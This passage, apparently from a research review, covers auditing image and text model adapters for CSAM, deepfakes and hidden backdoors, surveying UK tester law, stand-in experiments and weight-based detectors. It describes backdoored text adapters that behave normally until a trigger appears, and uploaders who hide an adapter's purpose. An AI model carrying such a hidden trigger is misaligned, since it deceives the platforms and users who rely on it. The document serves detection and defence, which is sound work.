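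Hosting sites have separate protection. A site is not liable for a user's upload if it didn't know that the file was an image-generator and removes it promptly once it finds out. The Act doesn't specify whether a high score from an automatic detector counts as knowledge, so a site that screens uploads would be wise to investigate flagged files quickly.

### Who may test in the United Kingdom

Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for a list of offences. The list includes making and possessing CSAM, possessing an image-generator, and several offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images. Authorised testers could investigate whether someone had adapted a model to produce illegal material, or test whether a model could produce it.

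The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise each tester without a vote. Section 111 is in force, but it protects a tester only if the regulations have been made and ministers have authorised that tester.

AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the IWF as one possible tester, and the government's memorandum says ministers could also authorise staff in government departments. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on the detailed conditions, which should prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect researchers' wellbeing.

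The European Union had no settled common rule on AI-generated CSAM when the IWF published its March 2026 report. Legislators were still negotiating a law that the IWF hoped would criminalise all such material. An auditor working in several member states would have to check each country's law.

### Testing with a harmless stand-in

Researchers can stay within the law by testing a harmless request that poses a similar technical problem. Creţu and colleagues did this to examine a defence that child-safety organisations recommend and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to adopt. The defence is to remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. Removing only CSAM isn't enough, because an image model can combine things it has seen separately. A model that never learned to draw children should, in theory, be unable to produce CSAM.

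The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for CSAM. They measured how many queries someone would need for a chosen chance of getting at least one such picture by solving the earlier formula for repeated tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, for $k$. For example, if 1% of queries succeed, a 95% chance requires 299 queries. Multiplying the number of queries by the time each one takes shows how much work the defence creates for an offender. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim for a very long time, such as 20 years, which would be about 126 million queries at five seconds per picture.

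They began by checking whether software could find all the children in a dataset. They tested more than 20 methods, including keyword searches of captions, language models, models that answer questions about pictures, and software that estimates age from faces. The best method found 94% of the children. If 5% of a collection of two billion pictures showed children, that method would miss six million of those pictures.

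Next, the researchers trained image models on two public datasets, with and without filtering. People recorded whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses, how old the child seemed and whether the picture looked like a photograph.

Filtering made the task only slightly harder. Someone needed at most 12 prompts to get a child wearing glasses with high probability, a few more than with an unfiltered model. If "high probability" means 95%, at least 22% of queries to the filtered model succeeded. At five seconds per query, 12 queries take a minute. Filtering did have some effect on the images, because the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

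Further training removed most of that effect. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children, the filtered models needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered models, and the children in their images looked only two years older. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when the filter had missed no children.

Filtering also had side effects, such as making the models worse at drawing playgrounds and at drawing young women in response to prompts for "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection if the developer keeps the weights private, and none if anyone can download them.

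### What the stand-in can and cannot establish

The experiment is good evidence that the filters failed at their immediate task, which was to make the models unable to draw children. The models drew them within a dozen tries. A developer therefore can't claim that similar filters make a model safe by leaving it unable to draw children.

If the filtered models had never drawn a child wearing glasses, that would have been weaker evidence of safety than drawing one was of risk, as is true of any clean result. Someone could also still have fine-tuned the models to draw one.

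The 12-prompt figure also doesn't carry over to CSAM, which could take far more prompts or fewer. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and some of the children the filter missed may have been wearing them, so the models may have seen the exact combination in training. Sexual content affects much more of the picture, and a developer may have filtered that too. Kale and colleagues cite research in which image models needed a certain number of training examples before they could combine concepts, and that number may differ between pairs of concepts.

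The test's definition of success may also make misuse look easier than it is. The test counted any picture of a child in glasses as a success, whereas an offender may want a realistic picture, a child of a certain age or the likeness of a particular child. But a picture can be illegal without meeting any of those requirements. A child who looks older is still legally a child, so the six-year difference offers limited reassurance.

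The researchers also filtered the training data for only part of the system. They trained the network that removes noise themselves but used an existing text encoder, which could already have learned about children from its own training data. This is normal because training everything from scratch is expensive. A developer who filtered the data for every part might get better protection, but fine-tuning could still undo it.

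This stand-in is much less useful to a platform that has to judge uploads. Almost any general image model can draw a child wearing glasses, so the platform can't tell from a pass whether someone has specialised an adapter for abuse. An adapter trained on CSAM might do no better on the test than its base model. Stand-ins can still help researchers develop detectors, and some researchers have used a person's age as the stand-in when developing methods that examine only an adapter's weights.

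Another indirect test, where adult pornography is legal, is to prompt a model separately for adult sexual content and for ordinary pictures of children. If the model can't produce one of them, prompts alone are unlikely to produce the combination. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model trained without any pictures of people, whose developers could not get it to draw a person. But few users want an image model that can't draw people. If a model can produce both kinds of content, the test doesn't show whether it will combine them.

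### Why standard methods fit poorly

Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, argue that the legal ban is one of several reasons why the usual methods of AI safety research don't suit CSAM. Researchers usually assume that they can collect examples of a harm, make a model produce it, publish a benchmark and ask people to check the results. With CSAM, the law restricts the first three steps, and the material can traumatise reviewers. Offenders also work to get around safeguards, so developers disclose few details of their defences.

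The paper lists 15 open problems, and several concern work that an auditor might otherwise borrow from elsewhere:

- **Finding out what a model trained on.** Existing methods of extracting training pictures rely on prompting the model to reproduce them, which for CSAM would break the law.
- **Blocking harmful fine-tuning.** Many methods make a model resistant by training it on the task they want to block, which a developer can't do without access to the material.
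- **Recognising known harmful models.** Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies of a model file, as with pictures.
- **Writing realistic prompts.** Red-teamers' prompts may not resemble those that offenders use, and few organisations have access to offenders' prompts.

Kale and colleagues call for audits that don't generate images, wider use of stand-in data, and hashes that still match after small changes to a model. They also say that no one has explored auditing models for CSAM with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In later or parallel work, Africa and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that an auditor can learn something useful from weights or activations without first understanding the whole mechanism.

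The argument is most convincing for problems where researchers can't lawfully obtain the data or outputs they need. It is weaker for some others on the list, such as watermarks that people can remove and AI agents that criminals can misuse. These are serious problems for child safety, but they also arise with fraud and other abuse, where researchers can use ordinary test data. Progress on them may not require a separate approach.

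### The case for protecting testers

Legal protection would let developers test whether their safeguards work against CSAM. At present, they can show that a model refuses a stand-in request or that a filter blocks certain words, but they can't confirm that either safeguard works against CSAM itself. AISI calls the methods available to most companies indirect and imperfect.

An authorised test need not produce many illegal pictures. A tester who wants to establish that a model can make CSAM could stop after the first one. Showing that a model rarely makes it would take hundreds or thousands of tries, by the rule of three, but almost all of the outputs would be harmless. Testers would need to produce many illegal pictures only to measure the harm rate of a model that fails often, and a developer can decide to fix such a model without knowing its exact rate.

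The main argument against a broad research exemption is that offenders could use it as an excuse. Authorising each organisation individually reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Test images could leak, and the UK government wants the option of criminal penalties because, according to its memorandum, an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. Reviewers would also be exposed to the outputs.

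The UK scheme also seems too small to cover adapted models. A few authorised organisations could test major base models before release, but not the hundreds of thousands of variants that users make afterwards. AISI accepts that checks on base models can't fully prevent misuse, particularly once people can run a model on their own machines. The fine-tuning results from Creţu and colleagues support this, since a base model could pass an authorised test and then, with only modest further training, regain an ability that its developer had removed.

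Testing under the Act will be voluntary. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a UK children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). Careless developers have the least reason to apply for authorisation, so a voluntary scheme may mostly test companies that already take the problem seriously. For companies that work across borders, a UK authorisation is no defence to a charge under US law.

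The objection is strongest for adapters that imitate a particular child. Generating images to test such an adapter could create a new abuse image of a real victim, even if the tester has a good purpose and legal protection. For these adapters, a method that can identify them without generating anything is preferable, even where the law permits generating test images.

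## Detecting harmful specialisation without producing outputs

Training an adapter changes only the weights in its file, and those changes depend on the pictures or text that the maker used. An auditor may therefore be able to work out what an adapter is for without asking the model to produce anything. Researchers have tried this with image models in three ways: measuring how well an adapted model predicts the noise in known pictures, recording its activations while it processes random noise, and analysing the weights without running the model.

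### PAIA: errors on example pictures

An auditor can use Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing, or PAIA (2025), to check whether an adapted image model has learned a particular concept, such as a celebrity's face. The auditor needs the adapted model, its base model, about ten pictures of the concept and at least 100 pictures of unrelated things.

The software adds known noise to a picture and has both models predict that noise. A model that trained on a face should make smaller errors on pictures of it than the base model does. PAIA's developers call the difference the calibrated error:

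$$\mathcal{L}^t = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_{W'}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{W}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $p$ is the encoded prompt and $\epsilon$ is the noise the software added. The two predictions come from the adapted weights $W'$ and the base weights $W$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the example pictures. Suppose the squared error on pictures of a celebrity is 0.10 for the base model and 0.07 for the adapted one, so the calibrated error is −0.03. If the errors on unrelated landscapes are 0.10 and 0.11, the calibrated error is +0.01. The gap between the two calibrated errors suggests that the adapted model has learned the celebrity's face.

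The auditor may not know the right prompt, though, because the uploader may have hidden the trigger word. The prompt matters most in the early steps of generation, when the model settles what the picture will show. Those are also the steps where the calibrated error best separates learned concepts from unrelated ones. The later steps mostly add texture and depend less on the prompt. PAIA deals with this by using a different version of the adapted model for each half of the process:

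$$\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{cond}} = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_{W''}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{W}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big] & \text{early steps } (t > T/2)\\[4pt] \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_{W'}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{W}(x_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big] & \text{late steps } (t \le T/2)\end{cases}$$

$T$ is the total number of steps, and $t$ counts down from $T$ as the noise disappears. $W''$ is the adapted model with its cross-attention layers reset to their base values. The prompt enters the network through these layers, so resetting them makes the early errors less sensitive to a wrong prompt. For $p$, the auditor uses a software-generated caption of each picture. In the developers' tests, these captions worked almost as well as the true prompts, and an empty prompt did only slightly worse.

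The auditor still has to decide how low an error must be to count as evidence. PAIA uses an outlier detector called an isolation forest, trained only on the errors from the unrelated pictures. The detector repeatedly splits the data at random cut-offs and classes a point as unusual if it ends up alone after only a few splits. If the pictures of the concept give unusual errors, the auditor concludes that the model has learned the concept.

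In the controlled tests, the developers trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters, with one to three concepts in each adapter. They give the total as 320, although the groups they describe add up to 240. For adapters with one concept, PAIA was right 92% of the time in both groups. Six rival methods generated pictures and classified them, and the best was right 75% of the time for celebrities and 79% for cartoons. PAIA did just as well when the trigger word was unrelated to the concept, scoring 94% and 92%.

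The 92% may be slightly too high, because the developers seem to have compared several outlier detectors on the same models they used to calculate it. Two of the alternatives scored 89% and 90% for celebrities, but two others scored only 64% and 53%.

On 690 popular community adapters from Civitai, PAIA's accuracy ranged from 93% for films to 97% for cartoons. Most adapters specialised in a recognisable person or character, and PAIA's developers left out those that only changed a picture's style. For each adapter, they tested ten pictures of its subject and ten unrelated ones. Many mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two from the same film. Such mistakes could be a problem when auditing for harm, because the auditor often has to separate a forbidden category from a similar one that the platform allows. None of the test concepts was harmful, so the figures don't show how well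 PAIA would find gore or hate.

The published tables list two running times for PAIA on celebrity models, about 54 and 483 seconds. The longer time is for checking a single concept from scratch, which includes computing the errors for the unrelated pictures. An auditor who checks a second concept on the same model can reuse those errors, so the second check takes about 54 seconds. The developers' claim that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than its rivals appears to rest on the shorter time. However, the errors depend on the adapter's weights, so a platform has to run the full check at least once for every new adapter. For a single concept, PAIA is therefore only about two to four times faster than the prompt searches, which took between 933 and 2,010 seconds. Checking ten concepts on one adapter would take about 16 minutes.

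PAIA suits harms that an auditor can lawfully illustrate. To find an adapter made for fake nude pictures of a known person, an auditor could use ordinary photographs of that person as examples, though a match would show only that the adapter had learned the face. Almost no one can use the method for CSAM, because the auditor would need illegal pictures as examples.

### Gaussian probing: activations from random noise

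Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, replaced the example pictures with random noise. Their method, Gaussian probing, came out in April 2026. The software loads an adapter into its base model, starts the denoising process from pure noise without a prompt, and records the activations in chosen layers at every step. It repeats this for many samples of noise and averages the results:

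$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

$\Delta$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ samples of noise, and $H^{(t)}$ holds the activations at step $t$. The result, $\Phi(\Delta)$, is a list of numbers with the same length for every adapter on a given base model. A linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the products, then sorts the adapters into categories.

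An adapter trained on pornography should push the model's activations in a characteristic direction even when nobody has asked for a picture. Noise is a natural input for testing this because diffusion models always start from it, and using it doesn't require guessing what users will request. When the changes to the weights are small, the activations shift roughly in proportion, which is some reason to expect that a simple classifier will be enough.

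Suriyakumar and colleagues count their method as non-generative because it never decodes an image, but the software runs 30 denoising steps, so the last one should leave a compressed picture in the computer's memory. An auditor who planned to run the method on suspected CSAM adapters would be wise to get legal advice about that compressed picture. As a precaution, the researchers decided against adjusting the noise to make detection easier, because the adjusted noise might lead the model to produce CSAM and the adjustment itself might count as intent.

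The method still takes substantial compute, even though it generates no pictures. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, it runs the network 15,360 times for each adapter, about as often as generating several hundred pictures would.

#### Adapters trained for the test

For a controlled test, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the rank, the learning rate, the number of training steps and other settings at random, so that a classifier could not use those settings as a shortcut. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev as base models. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the raw weights, compressed by random projection.

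Raw-weight classification and probing were both nearly perfect when the test adapters came from the same picture collections as the training adapters. Both still did well in a harder test that left one collection of each kind out of training. In that test, raw weights did better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and worse only on SDXL.

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that raw weights had this lead because they carry traces of particular collections, not because they reflect content. Their evidence comes from classifiers that had to tell two collections apart. A classifier using raw weights could separate two collections of ordinary pictures. Classifiers using probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX did little better than guessing at that task, but could easily tell ordinary pictures from pornography. This is good evidence that probing responds mainly to content on those two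 base models. It doesn't explain why raw weights did better in the harder test, since a classifier that had only learned to recognise particular collections should do badly on new ones.

The choice of layers to record also affects detection. Some adapters change only the text encoder, and the researchers missed these on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they recorded only the denoising network. Adding the text encoder's activations raised sensitivity by 28 percentage points.

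#### Community adapters with rescaled weights

Adapters from a real platform give classifiers more shortcuts. The researchers downloaded 493 ordinary and 525 adult SDXL adapters from Civitai. (They state a total of 1,118, but the two groups add up to 1,018.) Adult adapters typically had a higher rank (64 compared with 32) and a higher learning rate, so they tended to change the weights by larger amounts. A classifier that saw only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one that saw the compressed raw weights.

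To remove that shortcut, the researchers rescaled the test adapters so that every layer's change had the same size. They did not retrain the classifiers. The AUROC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while for probing it rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. The 0.832 has a margin of error of 0.095, so the true drop could be small. The researchers say that rescaling leaves an adapter's behaviour unchanged, which is doubtful because it alters the balance between layers. The result for probing holds either way, since that classifier didn't depend on the size of the changes.

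#### CSAM adapters

The most important test used adapters specialised for CSAM, which remained with authorised organisations throughout. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. The researchers trained it on some of the adapters and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every adapter was tested. The ordinary and adult adapters came from Civitai. The description is ambiguous about whether there were around 1,000 of these in total or around 1,000 of each kind.

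| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM | Adult adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 1.90% |

Classifiers trained on raw weights were much worse at separating CSAM adapters from the others, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. Raw weights contain so many numbers that a classifier can't learn reliably from a few dozen examples.

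The method detected every adapter in these small samples, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 15% of similar adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8% on SDXL and 4% on FLUX. These limits assume that the adapters are independent. If a few people made most of them, or trained them on the same pictures, the true limits are higher.

The adapters' origins could also have made the task easier. All the harmless ones came from Civitai, a public site, and the researchers do not disclose where the CSAM adapters came from. People who make CSAM adapters may use different software or settings from the average Civitai user, and the classifier could have detected those differences as well as differences in content. The rescaling test excludes only one such cue. Suriyakumar and colleagues rightly describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable in their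 data, not that detection would be near-perfect on a real platform.

False positives are hard to count from the table alone. An ordinary adapter flagged as CSAM is almost certainly a mistake, but some of the flagged adult adapters may really have been trained on CSAM, and the researchers recommend inspecting them further. The higher rate for ordinary adapters on FLUX may be partly due to the small number of noise samples, which the researchers limited to four per adapter instead of 512 because of computing and security constraints.

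Only authorised organisations can train the classifier, because training requires real CSAM adapters. These organisations need enough examples for each base model, and a platform would have to obtain a finished classifier from one of them.

### The weight fingerprint

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a method that needs neither CSAM adapters nor a working image model. For each chosen layer, the auditor multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices to get the update $\Delta W = BA$, then extracts one direction from it.

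The simplest possible adapter shows why that direction is informative. Suppose the adapter responds to a single cue $a$ in its input, such as a trigger word, and adds a single pattern $w$ to the output, such as a face. The update is then

$$\Delta W = \gamma\,w a^{\top}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $w$ multiplied by $\gamma$ and by the dot product $a \cdot x$, which measures how much of the cue the input contains. With $\gamma = 5$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (1, 0)$,

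$$\Delta W = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\4 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The adapter adds (6, 8) for the input (2, 7) and nothing for (0, 7), which lacks the cue. Each column of the matrix is either zero or points along (0.6, 0.8), so an auditor can recover $w$ from the matrix without knowing the cue. Doubling the strength gives columns (6, 8) and (0, 0), while changing the cue to (0, 1) moves the nonzero entries to the second column. The direction remains (0.6, 0.8) in both cases.

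Real updates mix several such terms. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, separates them:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is an output direction, each $v_i$ is an input direction, and each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of its term. The fingerprint joins the leading output direction $u_1$ from each chosen layer end to end. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives 12,480 numbers from 16 matrices. A simple classifier then learns to interpret the fingerprints. All of this can run on an ordinary processor, without the graphics hardware that runs image models.

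#### Results on harmless adapters

The researchers never trained or tested a harmful adapter. Their main benchmark has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one subject from seven categories: human faces of different ages, plant and animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land seen from above. The fingerprint separated each category from all the others with an average AUROC of 0.976.

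The classifier performed less well when it had to identify the right category. It was correct 76% of the time on average across the categories, far above the 14% expected from guessing, and most of its errors were between visually similar subjects. Age was the easiest category to recognise.

The other tests suggest that the direction of the change matters more than its size. The size of the update in each layer gave an AUROC of 0.850, and the input direction $v_1$ gave 0.822. In a variant of the same test, adding the second and third output directions to the first improved the result only from 0.979 to 0.985. The fingerprint also contained almost no information about the rank, learning rate or training software settings that the researchers had varied.

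Because each category came from its own collection of pictures, the classifier might have learned to recognise the collection instead of the subject. Africa and colleagues checked this with birds from two sources. A detector trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.957. Training on one source and testing on the other gave an AUROC of 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. The fingerprint does capture the subject, as the researchers conclude, but the drop suggests that the source of the pictures also contributed to the higher score.

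The apparent-age test avoids this problem because all the faces came from one collection of synthetic pictures. The researchers chose age as a lawful stand-in for the child-related part of CSAM. For 300 adapters trained on faces of children, youths or adults, the AUROC was 0.993. The researchers also tested the detector on 270 adapters trained on mixtures of child and adult faces, which were not in its training data. Its score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children in the mixture (rank correlation 0.94).

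#### Hidden triggers and unrelated adapters

A maker can train an adapter to look harmless unless the prompt contains a rare trigger. One experiment compared 60 adapters trained to produce a face of a particular age only after a trigger with 60 trained to do so without one. The AUROC for age was 0.83 for the triggered group and 1.00 for the other. Within the triggered group, it was 0.96 for children but 0.68 for youths.

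The paper compares the AUROC of 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which is the probability of guessing one of three ages correctly. The correct baseline is 0.5, the AUROC that random guessing gives. Against that baseline, the result for children is still strong, but the result for youths is fairly weak. Each age had only about 20 hidden adapters, so all these figures are uncertain.

Most uploads on a real platform have nothing to do with faces, and a detector that has to choose between "child", "youth" and "adult" could confidently assign an age to an adapter about textures. The researchers therefore ran the age detector on 627 unrelated adapters, and it never gave any age a probability above 0.7. Its highest probability averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 it would give if it rated all three ages equally likely. The results were similar for 627 SDXL adapters and for 100 adapters of people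 without age labels.

With no errors among 627 adapters, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.5% for adapters of this kind. But the 627 came from five tidy research collections with one subject each. Adapters on a platform often combine a character, a costume and a drawing style, and many harmless ones depict children. An age detector would probably flag an adapter made to illustrate a children's book, because it detects depictions of children whether or not they are abusive. Identifying abusive adapters would also require a detector for sexual content, and the researchers tested neither that detector nor the combination. It is also unknown whether the fingerprint of a real CSAM adapter would set off an age detector.

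The researchers also tried flagging any adapter whose fingerprint looked unusual, without using labelled examples. This worked for textures (0.96) and scenes (0.92), but for age it was no better than guessing (0.49). An auditor therefore has to decide which properties to look for and train harmless examples of each. A few examples may be enough, since six of the categories reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with three training adapters each and 0.97 with 80.

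### Probing and the fingerprint compared

Africa and colleagues ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the same harmless adapters.

| Task | Weight fingerprint | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Plant or animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The fingerprint did better on the two narrow tasks, but probing did better overall on the broad one because it was stronger on birds, scenes and textures. The comparison may understate what probing can do, because it used activations from a single part of the network, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several layers worked better.

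Combining the two methods helped because they made different mistakes. Three combinations raised the AUROC on the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995. One averaged the two classifiers' probabilities, and another used the prediction of whichever classifier was more confident about each adapter. The improvement is clearer in the share of adapters labelled correctly in each category, averaged across the categories. On the adapters used for this comparison, this was 74% for the fingerprint alone, 82% for probing alone, and between 88% and 90% for the combinations.

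The fingerprint works well even though Suriyakumar and colleagues found raw weights unreliable. The raw weights in their experiments kept the size of each change, which varied with the maker's training settings. The fingerprint discards size, and equalising it across layers left the AUROC for age at 0.992. Saving the weights at lower precision also made almost no difference. However, a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers could run into the other problem they found, too few CSAM adapters to learn from, which is one reason to train it on harmless stand-ins.

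A platform can't tell from the comparison which method would find more CSAM adapters, because only probing has been tested on them. An organisation with authorised access to such adapters could settle the question by extracting fingerprints from the 126 adapters in the probing study, which would require no image model, no pictures and very little computing.

### Text adapters with hidden triggers

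Two published studies of text adapters examine backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor teaches a model one simple rule, which links the trigger to a response. The adapter's update might then have one dominant term, while ordinary training spreads the change over many terms.

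To measure this, they used the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ of an update. Two of their statistics are concentration and entropy:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, concentration is 0.8 and entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, concentration is 0.4 and entropy is 1.09. The other statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The researchers computed all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, which reduced each adapter to 20 numbers.

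Three classifiers were trained to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones, one each for small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each was fitted with 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested on 50 new adapters of each kind. None of the three made any mistakes.

This test was easier than finding backdoors on a real platform. The researchers used the same two kinds of trigger in the training and test adapters, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular attacks. A backdoor with a more complicated response might not produce such a concentrated update. All the main tests also used one rank and one layer. Even for identical attacks, finding no misses among 50 adapters only puts an upper bound of about 6% on the miss rate.

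*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using only the size of the updates, for adapters of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, size was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61 depending on the model. Both results could be right if the statistic that reveals a backdoor depends on how each team trained its clean and backdoored adapters. If so, a platform couldn't rely on size, because it would reflect the makers' habits, as it did for image adapters.

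Neither study shows whether such statistics would reveal an adapter openly trained to give dangerous instructions. Such an adapter has no hidden trigger or single fixed response. Its training might look much like ordinary instruction training apart from the content, which a statistic such as concentration doesn't measure. The image fingerprint might be a better starting point, since it records the direction of a change as well as its shape. Gaussian probing would need adjusting, because text models start from tokens rather than noise.

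### Training and capability

All these methods detect traces of training, which don't always match what a model can do. In the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, the classifiers sorted the controlled adapters almost perfectly, even though some had trained on pornography for only one step, which would barely change a model's pictures. A platform that bans adapters trained on illegal material would want to catch such an adapter, but for a platform that cares about what users can generate, flagging it would be close to a false alarm.

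The opposite error is more worrying. An adapter may make harmful pictures easier to produce even if it wasn't trained on any. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless pictures raised every model's harm rate. A detector that looks for harmful training data should correctly find none in that fine-tuning, and so would miss the increase in harm.

Combining adapters causes a similar problem, since two adapters that each pass could be harmful together. None of the three image methods has been tested on merged or stacked adapters, although PAIA was tested on single adapters that had learned several concepts. Africa and colleagues analyse mathematically whether the fingerprint survives merging, but not what images the merged model can generate.

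Base models are also outside the scope of these tests. Each method compares an adapter either with its base model or with many other adapters for that model. A company that releases a new base model has no earlier version of the same kind to compare it with, and there may be too few similar models to train a classifier on. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work for base models. Auditors must also prepare the detectors again for each new base model, using a new set of labelled adapters.

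Another gap is that the researchers did not test the fingerprint on changes to the text encoder. In their survey of a hosting platform, about half of the image adapters with detailed training records had changed the text encoder, usually along with other parts. Probing covers the text encoder, which is another reason to use both methods. Uploaders may also try to evade detection. Africa and colleagues found evasion techniques that partly worked but withheld the details.

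## Screening a whole repository: order of checks, errors and cost

A platform that receives thousands of uploads a day can't practically run every check on every file, but it can run the checks that need little compute on everything and keep the more demanding ones for uploads that remain doubtful. Africa and colleagues propose their weight fingerprint for this kind of use, as one layer of moderation alongside metadata review and perceptual hashing. The law also affects the order, because a platform needs to pick out suspected CSAM adapters before any software prompts them.

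For image adapters, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Software compares each file with a list of files the platform has already removed, and reads the description, tags and training records. The platform blocks exact matches and sends pages that advertise a forbidden purpose to a moderator. Everything else moves on, along with the name of the base model and any trigger words.
2. A weight or activation check scores the adapter for each forbidden category. Low scorers go online. The platform withholds suspected CSAM adapters and refers them to an authorised organisation without prompting them. Other high scorers move on, labelled with the suspected category.
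3. Where the law allows, software prompts both the adapter and its base model, using the suspected category and the trigger words. An automatic labeller sorts the outputs. The flagged outputs move on, with a random sample of the rest and a comparison of the two harm rates.
4. People review those outputs and decide whether to publish, relabel, restrict or refuse the adapter. Their decisions add files to the list of removed ones and provide new examples for training the detectors.

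An upload with a harmless description still needs the weight check, because the uploader wrote the description. There may be no detector for merged models or for adapters built on new base models. The platform could skip the weight check and test these with prompts, but it would be wise to leave out sexual prompts, because without the check it can't rule out that someone specialised the model for CSAM.

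### What an upload's public page shows

Reading a page takes very little work, but the uploader controls what is on it. In their survey of 63,288 image adapters, Africa and colleagues found detailed training records in only 21%. These records list settings such as the learning rate, information about the training pictures, and how often captions and trigger words appeared. Another 45% came from a training program that saves only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. So how much a platform can learn depends largely on which program the uploader used.

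The researchers also searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs of a hidden purpose. About 12% listed a rare trigger word, which is weak evidence because hobbyists often use one to teach a model a particular face or object. Only 22 adapters combined a rare trigger with extra training on ordinary pictures, which can help hide an adapter's purpose. The low count is not very reassuring, because an uploader with something to hide can delete the record.

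Trigger words may be easiest to find for openly harmful models, where the platform needs them least. Yuan and colleagues collected the metadata of 100,200 Civitai adapters and found that most listed no trigger word. But people who advertise a model for a purpose have a reason to explain how to use it, and 77% of the openly harmful models that Wang and colleagues found listed at least one.

Auditors can learn a lot from a model's public page without generating any pictures. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used this approach in *Deepfakes on Demand* to audit image models for deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of identifiable people). On Civitai, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. They also hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face from their names and descriptions, and judged that about 2,080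 were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. At 30 seconds per model, that labelling would take about 128 hours.

A keyword filter on tags could easily fail. Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people, and uploaders tagged only 77 of the celebrity models "nude" and 46 "nsfw", so a filter for those two words would flag at most 123 of the 34,439. Uploaders tagged 4,998 models "sexy", but the pages alone can't show how many of those uploaders were avoiding the rules and how many had no sexual purpose.

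Software can also read the pages, as when Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort models. Two experts checked 500 of the sorted models and found that GPT-5 had a precision of 88% and a sensitivity of 94%. These figures measure how well GPT-5 recognised what a page advertised, not what the advertised model could do.

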